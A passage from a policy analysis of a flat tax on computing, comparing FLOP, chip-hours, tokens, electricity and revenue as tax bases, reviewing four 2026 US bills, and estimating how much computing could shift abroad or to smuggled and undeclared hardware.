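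The government could instead exempt particular institutions, such as universities. It would then have to prevent companies from running their own projects through a university partner. At a rate of 1%, a company that moved a $100 million run to an exempt partner would avoid $1 million in tax, and it would gain overall if the partner charged less than that for the use of its name.

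## What unit of computing could be taxed

A tax on all computing depends on how much computing is done, regardless of its purpose, so someone has to choose a unit to measure it. Premise 4 assumes that one unit will work for all computing.

The existing proposals use many. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data-centre electricity, computer equipment, tokens and AI companies' revenue, among others, but has no entry for a tax on operations. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law from a conservative group that drafts bills for US states, avoids the choice. It defines computing power by speed, memory, data throughput and energy use together. (The model law targets taxes that single out AI, so it might well allow a levy on all computing.)

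A tax on computing could be based on FLOP, chip-hours, tokens, electricity or revenue. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, and cloud companies often rent out computing by the chip-hour.

### One job on two generations of chip

Suppose a bank pays an AI company $30,000 to read its archive of contracts, 10 billion tokens in all, and write a short note on each. The company uses a model with 400 billion parameters, which needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the job takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

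The company can use Nvidia's A100 chips, from 2020, or H100s, from 2022. Nvidia lists top speeds for 16-bit numbers of 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. Chips wait for data much of the time, so this example assumes that the A100 sustains 125 trillion and the H100 400 trillion. The H100 can also calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The example uses illustrative rents of $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $3 for an H100, and assumes that they draw 0.8 and 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of the servers and cooling.

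The last column of the table shows the tax in the three cases, in order, with each rate set to collect $300 when the job runs on A100s.

| Base | A100 | H100 | H100, 8-bit numbers | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 8 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^21 | $300, $300, $300 |
| Chip-hours | 17,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | $300, $94, $47 |
| Tokens | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | $300, $300, $300 |
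| Electricity | 14,200 kWh | 7,800 kWh | 3,900 kWh | $300, $164, $82 |
| Revenue | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $300, $300, $300 |
| *Rent for the chips* | $26,700 | $16,700 | $8,300 | $300, $188, $94 |

The tax on rent, in the bottom row, is the benchmark because Premise 1 requires a tax that is the same percentage of the price for all computing. A tax on rent does this by design, at 1.1% in this example. The chip-hour tax falls from 1.1% of the rent on A100s to 0.6% on H100s. The electricity tax comes closest to the benchmark, at 1.1% and 1.0% respectively, but only because of the assumed rents. If H100s rented for $2, the electricity tax on them would be 1.5% of the rent.

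These taxes would have little effect on which chips the company uses. Moving from A100s to H100s saves $10,000 in rent but only $206 in chip-hour tax. The company would switch anyway, and the government would collect less from the same work.

### Cheap operations pay the highest rate

A tax per FLOP has the opposite bias. As a percentage of the price, the rate is

tax per FLOP ÷ price per FLOP,

so it rises as computing gets cheaper. In the example, the same $300 is 1.1% of the rent on A100s, 1.8% on H100s and 3.6% on H100s with 8-bit numbers.

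This gives nobody a reason to go back to old chips, because the job takes the same number of operations on old and new chips. It does affect the choice between methods that use different numbers of operations, as with training and inference earlier. Suppose a large model with 8-bit numbers and a model half its size with 16-bit numbers do the job equally well for the same rent. The large model performs twice as many operations at half the price each, so the company would owe twice the tax on it and will choose the smaller one.

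A legislature could correct for this by weighting each operation by the length of its numbers, as the US chip export rules do in their processing score. An 8-bit operation would then count half as much as a 16-bit one, and the two models would owe the same. But companies would then have a reason to report the lowest precision they could defend. Many models store their parameters as 4-bit numbers and expand them to 16 bits for the calculation. If officials let a company count such a model as 4-bit, the tax would fall by three quarters. A tax that covered only floating-point arithmetic would have a simpler gap, since chips can also run models with integer arithmetic, which California's threshold counts too.

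The bias also grows with time. If the price per FLOP fell by 30% a year, a fixed tax per FLOP that started at 1% of the price would reach about 6% after five years. Lawmakers would have to keep cutting the rate to hold the tax at the same share of the price.

### Who counts the operations?

Nobody outside the company has a direct record of FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers describe two ways to estimate them. One applies the rule of thumb to the model's size and training data. The other starts from the hardware:

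FLOP = chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved.

A cloud company can confirm the first three numbers, but the fourth usually comes from the developer. If the AI company in the example claimed that its H100s ran at 30% of top speed instead of 40%, its reported FLOP would drop by a quarter.

The two methods can also give different figures when everyone reports honestly. To save memory during training, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Doing this throughout adds about two operations per parameter for each token, so the chips perform about eight, compared with six under the rule. A tax law would have to specify which figure to use, and using the higher one would raise the bill by about a third.

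Such errors matter less for a threshold than for a tax. The 30% margin that the Commission allows makes no difference for most models, because they are far from the threshold. A tax depends on the exact amount of computing for every taxpayer. If a company owes $10 million, a 30% error changes its bill by $3 million.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper et al., 2025) proposes seven principles for standards that are hard to game, do not discourage developers from reducing risks, and work the same way across companies and countries. The paper concerns thresholds, where much of the difficulty is deciding which computing belongs to which model. The distillation loophole arises from this difficulty, and a levy avoids it because the company has already paid tax on the teacher model. A levy handles safety work less well. A regulator can leave safety testing out of a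 model's total, but exempting it from a levy would again encourage companies to relabel other computing as safety testing.

### Chip-hours and electricity

Chip-hours are much easier to verify than FLOP. Cloud companies already record them to bill customers. A company that runs its own chips could keep a similar log, but nobody else would have a reason to check it.

The weakness of a chip-hour tax is that it would charge the same for an hour on a slow chip as for an hour on a fast one. Buyers would gain by using faster chips, and chip makers by selling more computing power as a single chip. Nvidia's B200 already joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so the tax would need a rule on whether to count it as one chip or two. Officials could set a separate rate for each chip model, but those rates would have to track speed or price, and taxing the price directly would be simpler.

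Electricity is the best recorded of the five units, because the utility measures it, bills for it and has no incentive to understate it. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would also make data-centre operators report their electricity and water use to the government. Meters don't show what the chips did with the power, but a tax on all computing doesn't require that information.

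An electricity tax rewards people for using less electricity to do the same computing. Suppose cooling and other overheads add 50% to the electricity used by a data centre's computers. If the owner installs better cooling and cuts the overheads to 10%, the tax bill falls by 27% with no change in the computing. That is a benefit if the tax is meant to save energy, but it makes electricity use a worse measure of compute.

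The tax also raises costs more for some kinds of computing than for others. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 0.5% to the rent of either chip in the example. For a cryptocurrency miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and spends 70% of the budget on power, it would raise costs by 14%. Other policies can widen this gap by subsidising equipment. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, reports that Virginia kept a much older tax break for the industry when it approved its tax on data-centre electricity. That tax break mainly reduces the cost of equipment.

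### Tokens and revenue

AI companies count tokens to bill customers, which makes tokens convenient to tax. But their software determines how much text each token covers. If the AI company in the example raised the average from four characters to five, the bank's archive would count as 8 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, and the tax would fall from $300 to $240. The company could also bill in a new unit worth a thousand of the old tokens, without changing the model.

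Tokens also differ in how much computing they need. By the rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion parameters uses 400 times as many operations per token as a model with one billion. Much computing, from weather forecasts to payroll, involves no tokens, so a token tax could not cover all computing.

Revenue is the most familiar base. Companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, and auditors check it. But a tax on revenue would miss computing that a company uses itself or gives away, and would give companies a reason to bundle AI with other products. A company that sells office software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for $10 could offer both for $30 and attribute $28 to the software. Taxing all the company's sales would remove that incentive, but the result would be a general sales tax rather than a tax on computing.

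### Auditing a token tax

The most detailed plan for measuring tokens comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. They propose a tax set as a percentage of what AI companies charge final customers for tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect it, wherever the data centre is. Businesses that buy AI to make something else would pay nothing, and neither would AI companies with revenue below some threshold.

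They assume that a company will try to cheat, and they list several ways it could. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one valid way, so the company can report the division with the fewest tokens. It can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it names. It can also leave reasoning tokens out of its count, which a model produces while working on a problem and the customer never sees.

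Their answer is to make the cloud company that runs the model act as an intermediary, with an audit in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Norway has used a similar "norm" approach to stop companies from understating their income. A commission would keep the averages up to date and set separate rates for different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.
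3. If there is no reliable average, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably, so for now every audit would need the third. Companies would resist that stage most because it exposes their trade secrets.

The plan has other weak points. Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and own the data centres that run them. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a company, but no independent party would hold its logs. The second stage would also create a new threshold. A company would pay the standard amount only if it reported suspiciously few tokens, so one with unusually heavy use could report a figure just above the cut-off and pay tax on that.

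Customers' invoices might be a better check than the logs. A company that bills by the token wants to report a high count to its customers and a low one to the tax office, which can compare the two if it sees both. This works only for tokens that somebody buys. Irwin and colleagues describe companies that run a model on their own hardware as a core problem for the scheme, and suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the chips. A government that had both could tax the chips directly and would have little need to count tokens.

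### Tokens or FLOP?

Irwin and colleagues consider a FLOP tax one of the most serious alternatives to their token tax and concede that it may be easier to audit. They prefer tokens partly because token records show how people use a model, which would let the government set different rates for different models. They also argue that tokens track the economic value of AI more steadily. If a company improves its software so that it needs half as many FLOP to write the same 1,000 tokens of code, the FLOP tax halves and the token tax stays the same, although the code replaces as much human work as before.

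The second argument is correct for a fixed charge per token, but the proposed tax is a percentage of the price. If competition forces the AI company to pass on its savings, the price falls and the token tax falls with it. In the earlier example, if the company cut its price in line with the lower rent for H100s, the bank would pay $18,750 instead of $30,000, and a 1% tax would raise $188 instead of $300.

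Irwin and colleagues' first argument is irrelevant if the aim is a flat levy, which has a single rate. They want to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers, so they reasonably look for a unit that follows the value of the work. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for asking "which tax?" before deciding what the tax should achieve. The choice of unit depends on that aim. Electricity suits someone worried about power grids, and revenue suits someone who wants a share of AI companies' income, but neither was designed to treat all computing alike.

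### Four American bills

Members of Congress introduced four bills in 2026 that would tax AI companies or data centres in quite different ways. Applied to the bank's job, with unemployment low, they give:

| Bill and sponsor | What determines the tax | What it leaves out | Tax on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044, Casar | The larger of 2% of token value and 3% of AI sales | Smaller companies; some research and non-profit use | $900 |
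| Make AI Work for Americans Act, Kelly | Data, in units of 10 kilobytes | All but the largest technology companies | Depends on the charge per unit |
| H.R. 10102, Salinas | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Sites of 1 megawatt or less | $142 on A100s, $78 on H100s |
| S. 4825, Sanders | Half of the company's equity | Companies with AI receipts of $200 million or less | None |

Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10044 on 6 August. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) describes its purpose as "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage". The bill covers companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, such a company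 would owe each year the larger of

token amount = 2% × fair market value of the tokens it processes

transaction amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + covered dealings with related companies).

These rates apply while unemployment is at most 5%, on a measure called U-4 that includes people who have given up looking for work. Both rates rise if unemployment does.

TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax* carries an interview in which Casar says the government would take the higher of the two amounts because companies might redefine a token to reduce their tax. But if the token amount depends on market value, as PRIA reports, redefining tokens would not reduce it. A company that made its tokens twice as long would process half as many, each worth twice as much.

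The token amount matters more for computing that nobody pays for, but it exceeds the transaction amount only if the company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its sales. A company with $1 billion in sales at market prices owes $30 million. It could process another $500 million worth of tokens for its own research or for free users before its tax went up. H.R. 10044 is therefore mostly a 3% tax on AI sales that only partly covers in-house use.

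Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because their developer may never sell access to them. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company using such a model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax would then depend on the purpose of the computing, which a flat levy was supposed to make irrelevant. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own chips, it could argue that it wasn't reducing workforce costs because no employee would ever have read 10 billion tokens of old contracts. If that argument succeeded, the bank would owe nothing, while a rival that bought the same service from an AI company would bear a 3% tax.

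Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising, "excess profits", and AI usage "based on generated data". Leahey (2026), a commentator on tax and technology, calls some of the bill's choices odd and quotes a criticism that it puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

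Kilobytes are harder to redefine than tokens, because they do not depend on the company's software in the same way. But they measure data rather than computing. A small model might write ten kilobytes of English text, roughly 2,500 tokens, in a moment, while a large model might work for hours on a mathematical problem whose answer is the same length. The same text also takes up far more space as a picture of a page than as plain characters. If the tax applies only to generated data, as Roll Call's wording suggests, the bank would pay only for the short notes the model writes, and not for the 40 gigabytes it reads, which account for nearly all the computing.

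The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102), which Representative Andrea Salinas introduced on 13 August, is the closest of the four to a flat levy on computing. It would charge data centres 1 cent for every kilowatt-hour they use, whether or not they are used for AI. It defines a data centre as any facility that can draw more than 1 megawatt and mainly contains electronic equipment "used to process, store, or transmit digital information". Warner's bill would withdraw a tax break from data centres only if at least 20% of their use is for developing or running AI, according to the Tax Foundation. An owner at 19% would therefore have a reason to stay below the threshold.

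H.R. 10102 would tax electricity used for in-house work and open-weight models at the same rate as all other electricity used in the building. Techstrong.it reports that the tax also covers power generated on site, so an operator could not avoid it by building a gas turbine there. Salinas's office expects the tax to raise about $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours.

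The exception is the 1-megawatt limit. It creates a notch, because a site that exceeds it owes tax on all its electricity, up to $87,600 a year for a site just above the limit. An untaxed site could power about 700 of the H100s in the example. Together they could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is nearly the European threshold for systemic risk. An operator could also try to avoid the tax by dividing a larger site, and whether that worked would depend largely on how officials interpreted the word "facility".

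Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4825, introduced on 18 June, does not tax computing by the unit. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Those companies would hand over shares equal to half of their equity, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Once a company had crossed the threshold, using another chip-hour would not increase what it owed. A company worth $4 billion would keep all its shares if its receipts were $199 million, but would give up shares worth $2 billion if they were $201 million. It would therefore have a strong incentive to delay a few contracts or sell off a division. Computing that a company performs for itself produces no receipts, so a well-funded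 laboratory that sold nothing could train models of any size without reaching the threshold.

### Computing without a price

Premise 4 doesn't hold for any physical unit. FLOP, chip-hours, tokens and kilowatt-hours each rank the same jobs differently, and none stays in a fixed proportion to the price. The tax that fits premise 1 is therefore a percentage of what people pay for computing. This is straightforward for rented chips, because the cloud company can add the tax to its invoice.

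But the largest developers own many of their chips, so there is no invoice for much of the computing they use. Suppose one company rents 10,000 H100s all year at $3 an hour and pays $263 million. Another buys the same number of chips, which cost $50,000 each including servers and buildings and last four years. Electricity adds about $900 a year for each chip, for a total of $134 million a year. A 1% levy on actual spending would collect $2.6 million from the first company and $1.3 million from the second. The difference would give companies a further reason to own their chips, or to merge with a business that does.

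The government could instead tax owned chips on what they would cost to rent. H.R. 10044 takes a similar approach when it values tokens at their fair market price. Rental prices for common chips like the H100 are easy to find, and officials could publish a value for each model every few months. The two companies in the example would then owe the same tax. This method works less well for chips that a company designs for itself and never rents out. Officials would have to estimate their value from the speed and power use of the most similar chip on the market, and the owner would know much more than they did about how good the chip was.

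## Shifting: computing that the tax does not reach

A levy set as a percentage of the price avoids the problem of units, but it works only on computing that the tax office can find and reach. Premise 5, that no useful hardware lies outside the tax base, is false if read literally, because no government can tax every chip in the world. The levy can still work if using the chips it misses costs more than paying the tax.

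### When leaving pays

Let P be the price of the computing where it is taxed, t the tax rate, and C the cost of doing the same work by an untaxed route. If that route is illegal, let q be the chance of getting caught and F the back tax and fines that would follow. A developer gains by leaving if

t × P > (C − P) + q × F.

The left side is the tax saved. The right side is the extra cost of the untaxed route plus the expected penalty.

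At $3 per chip per hour, $500 million rents about 76,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, enough for a training run of roughly 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could try to avoid the tax on such a run by using a foreign data centre, undeclared hardware, or many small devices.

Foreign data centres need not cost much more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The differences are modest because servers make up most of the investment and sell for similar prices everywhere. Even if a long war delayed construction in the United Arab Emirates by a year and raised insurance costs, the lifetime value of a data centre there would be only about 7.8% lower than that of an American one. Suppose the foreign chips cost 5% more to rent and moving data and staff costs another $5 million. The extra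 cost is $30 million.

The best evidence on undeclared hardware comes from chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their resale price at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. If servers account for $350 million of the run's cost and undeclared ones cost 50% more, using undeclared servers adds $175 million. If the developer also has a one-in-four chance of having to pay twice the tax, the expected penalty is half the tax.

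Shifting training to small devices is the most expensive option. Rahman estimates that training over slow connections costs about three times as much, which implies an extra $1 billion. That estimate was for a much smaller run, so the extra cost may be higher.

The table gives the developer's gain from leaving, with losses as negative numbers.

| Untaxed route | 3% levy ($15 million) | 30% levy ($150 million) | 100% levy ($500 million) | Rate at which leaving pays |
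|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre | −$15 million | $120 million | $470 million | 6% |
| Undeclared hardware | −$168 million | −$100 million | $75 million | 70% |
| Many small devices | −$985 million | −$850 million | −$500 million | 200% |

This developer stays at home under a 3% levy but goes abroad under a 30% levy. Undeclared hardware matters mainly if the government first makes going abroad unattractive.

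The 70% figure for undeclared hardware depends heavily on the markup, which Chinese buyers pay because they can't buy the chips openly. A developer in a country that merely taxed computing could buy chips legally and leave them off its tax return. With no markup, a one-in-four chance of paying double the tax would deter nobody at any tax rate. The penalty would have to be at least four times the tax. But 76,000 H100s draw about 107 megawatts with their servers and cooling. The electricity company would notice that much demand, so the chance of getting caught should be far higher than one in four for a run of this size.

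### Building somewhere else

The $30 million in the example is the extra cost for a developer that prefers to stay, but a company choosing where to build its next data centre may have no such preference. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the UAE ranks slightly ahead of the United States before accounting for war, so even a small levy could decide where the company builds.

The cost of delay limits this effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. That is more than the cost of losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million) or of electricity doubling in price ($441 million). A project takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

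Such a data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. If the owner had to absorb a 3% levy, it would pay about $72 million in the first year. At that rate, the levy would take more than seven years to cost as much as a one-year delay. A 30% levy would cost more than the delay within the first year. These figures are rough, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any single number. Still, the figures suggest that a low levy would rarely send a project to a slower country, though it might send one to a country that builds equally fast.

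*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that an American tax would just send AI investment elsewhere, and mentions Brazil, Mexico and the UAE as places that already attract it. The commentary does not estimate how much would move. The warning is probably right for a 30% tax on data centres. It is much less convincing at 3%, and it applies only if moving the chips avoids the tax, as moving share trades from Stockholm to London avoided Sweden's tax on them.

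### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that train the best-known models often own very little computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs when Epoch AI compiled *AI Chip Owners*, its guide to the ownership data.

Location is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and domestic production figures, reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everywhere else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5%.

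The ownership data exclude smuggled chips and assign a significant minority of capacity to unnamed "other" owners. They record who owns a chip, but not who uses it or where it is.

One developer could probably move abroad easily, but if every American developer tried, foreign rents would rise until moving no longer saved money. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, measured by top speed with 8-bit numbers. If 18% of that capacity was outside the United States and China, it equaled about 3.6 million H100s. The $500 million run needs only 2% of that.

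That protection would not last long, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold over the next year will make up about 60% of all capacity sold by then, and those sold over the next two years about 84%. A country could keep all its installed chips and still lose most of its share of computing if new chips are installed elsewhere.

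Epoch AI's figures also leave out phones, laptops and gaming computers. A recent high-end phone can perform about 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and an H100 almost 2,000 trillion. By that measure, a billion such phones would match nearly 18 million H100s, close to the world's whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. But phones overheat, run on batteries and have slow connections, so they are almost useless for training a large model, though they can run small models well. A tax on cloud computing alone would give people a slight reason to answer simple requests on their own devices. At 3%, the tax on a $20 monthly subscription is at most 60 cents, so few people would buy a better phone to avoid it.

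### After China banned Bitcoin mining

The largest forced move of computing so far was in Bitcoin mining. Miners use specialised chips to make vast numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and earn new coins when they succeed. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and provinces closed the mines over the following weeks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimates how mining power is divided among countries:

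| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's recorded share fell to zero by July, only two months after the announcement. In September it jumped to 22%.

The sudden return casts doubt on the zero, because nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month. The Cambridge data come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and the pools locate members by their internet addresses. A miner can make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in another country by routing its connection through a server in that country. The Cambridge researchers thought many Chinese miners had probably hidden this way in July and August and later become less careful. If so, some of the mining recorded as growth abroad that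 summer was in China. The sample also covered only a little over a third of the world's mining power, and its miners may not have been typical.

Total mining power is a useful check because analysts can infer it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, wherever the miners are. It fell by about half between mid-May and early July, and recovered by the end of the year. Many Chinese machines therefore did shut down, and new or relocated machines abroad and hidden ones in China took about half a year to make up the loss. The fall also inflates other countries' gains in share, since the United States' share would have risen during the summer even if American miners had added nothing.

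A ban is far harsher than a levy. It resembles an extremely high tax, under which all three routes in the earlier example might be profitable, and Chinese miners evidently used both foreign sites and undeclared hardware. Mining was also unusually easy to move, because the machines work independently and need little more than electricity and a basic internet connection. Ordinary AI training requires fast links between machines, so developers would probably move more slowly and find it harder to hide. Still, China apparently missed or tolerated about a fifth of the world's mining power after banning the industry.

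The miners who went abroad did not always escape tax. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity after the influx of miners, and from January 2022 it charged them an extra fee for every kilowatt-hour they used.

### Smuggled AI chips

The AI chips that reached China despite the US export limits give some idea of how much hardware can escape official control.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's.

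Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legal buyers. Epoch AI reduced this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by how many chips each sells. The two central estimates are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. But the first method depends on what share of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI could only place between 10% and 80%. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

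The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed has also drawn press investigations and official scrutiny. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as only a possible diversion.

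Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade seldom match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by recording errors.

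How much smuggling a levy would cause depends on its rate. Smugglers evading the chip ban could earn markups of 50 to 100%. Someone selling undeclared chips to avoid a 3% levy could save the buyer only 3%, which wouldn't pay for the front companies and false papers. A 100% levy would create about the same incentive as the ban.

Tax inspectors would have one advantage over customs officers, who lose a shipment once they miss it. An inspector who finds undeclared chips in their third year could charge tax for all three years. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal many earlier transactions.

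### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally use the chips they couldn't buy by legally renting them from data centres in other countries.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and the upper one is all the capacity that might have been available to rent. King thinks the amount is probably near the lower figure, which would make rented computing about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated about 1 million. Cloud companies don't publish the figure, and King knows of none that gives it to the US government.

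A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips are for a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

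"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 1% of what the $500 million run needs. A Chinese developer could in theory split that run across a hundred data centres, each just under the limit. The rule makes this harder by adding together the scores of data centres that share work over a network.

It also depends on the customer rather than the building, using the same parent-company test as the limits on chip purchases. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed this test, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

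Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems now often use the same kind of large model as other AI, so officials may have to work out what a customer's computation is for. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties, including restrictions on what they sell to the United States.

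It is much too early to know how well the rule works, but it shows how a government can reach foreign data centres if they depend on something it controls. The United States could similarly supply chips only to foreign data centres that report their American customers for tax. Few other countries have that kind of leverage, and it will weaken as China and others make better chips.

### Where to collect the tax

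A government can charge the tax when a company buys a chip, when a data centre runs it, when a cloud company sends a bill, or when a customer uses the computing. These choices would tax very different companies, and Ramzanali sorts proposals for taxing AI partly by who would pay.

| Collection point | Who pays the tax office | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Chip makers or importers | Chips already installed, and computing bought from abroad |
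| Data centre | The operator | Foreign data centres and small devices |
| Cloud bill | The cloud company | Companies that use their own chips |
| Point of use | The customer | Whatever the customer fails to report |

Chip sales are the simplest to tax because there are so few sellers. At the growth rate above, a tax on new chips would cover most of the stock within a year. But a company that runs a chip day and night would pay the same as one that leaves it idle half the time. The tax would also need a higher rate than a levy on rent to raise the same amount. In the earlier example, an H100 with its server and building cost $50,000 and rented for $3 an hour. Over four years of constant use, a 3% levy on that rent would raise about $3,150, equivalent to a 6.3% tax on the purchase. If rents fell over the four years, the equivalent rate would be lower. A developer that rented chips abroad would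 avoid the tax completely, and the US Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the United States could not simply add the tax to chips it ships to foreign data centres.

Taxing data centres captures in-house computing, which matters because Google and Meta use so many of their own chips. Large sites are also hard to conceal. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But the tax depends on where the data centre is, so companies can still avoid it by computing abroad.

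Cloud bills contain most of what a tax office would want to know. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, the type of chip and the power drawn, so Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible now. The bills don't cover in-house computing. Also, no single cloud company can see what a customer rents from its competitors, which would matter for a training threshold but not for a flat levy, since a flat levy doesn't require adding up a customer's use.

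A government could tax computing at the point of use by asking customers to declare it or by having the chip measure it. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but owners can access those counters through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would take another four years to become widespread. For now, customers would have to declare their own use. Large companies with auditors might do so fairly honestly, but individuals rarely would.

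The best choice today is probably to tax data-centre operators on the computing they do for themselves and have cloud companies add the levy to domestic customers' bills. This would cover most computing inside the country without taxing any of it twice, but foreign computing needs a further rule.

### Taxing the customer's country

Value-added taxes already deal with a similar problem. When a French household buys a digital service from an American company, the seller charges French VAT, because the tax depends on where the customer lives. A foreign seller can register in one EU country and pay the VAT for all 27 there. Business customers normally declare the tax themselves.

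A compute levy could work the same way. An American developer that rented $500 million of chips in Malaysia would owe the United States $15 million at 3%, just as it would at home. The left side of the condition for leaving would fall to zero, so the developer would have no tax reason to go, even at a rate of 100%. Foreign customers of American data centres would pay nothing to the United States, so the levy wouldn't make American cloud companies lose business abroad. But domestic customers might then pretend to be foreign. Internet addresses would be unreliable evidence of where customers are, as the miners who disguised their location in 2021 showed. Bank details and company registers would be better.

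Training causes a more serious problem. Suppose the developer sets up a UAE subsidiary that rents the chips, trains the model and licenses it to the parent company. The customer on the cloud bill is now in the UAE, and the parent imports a licence rather than computing.

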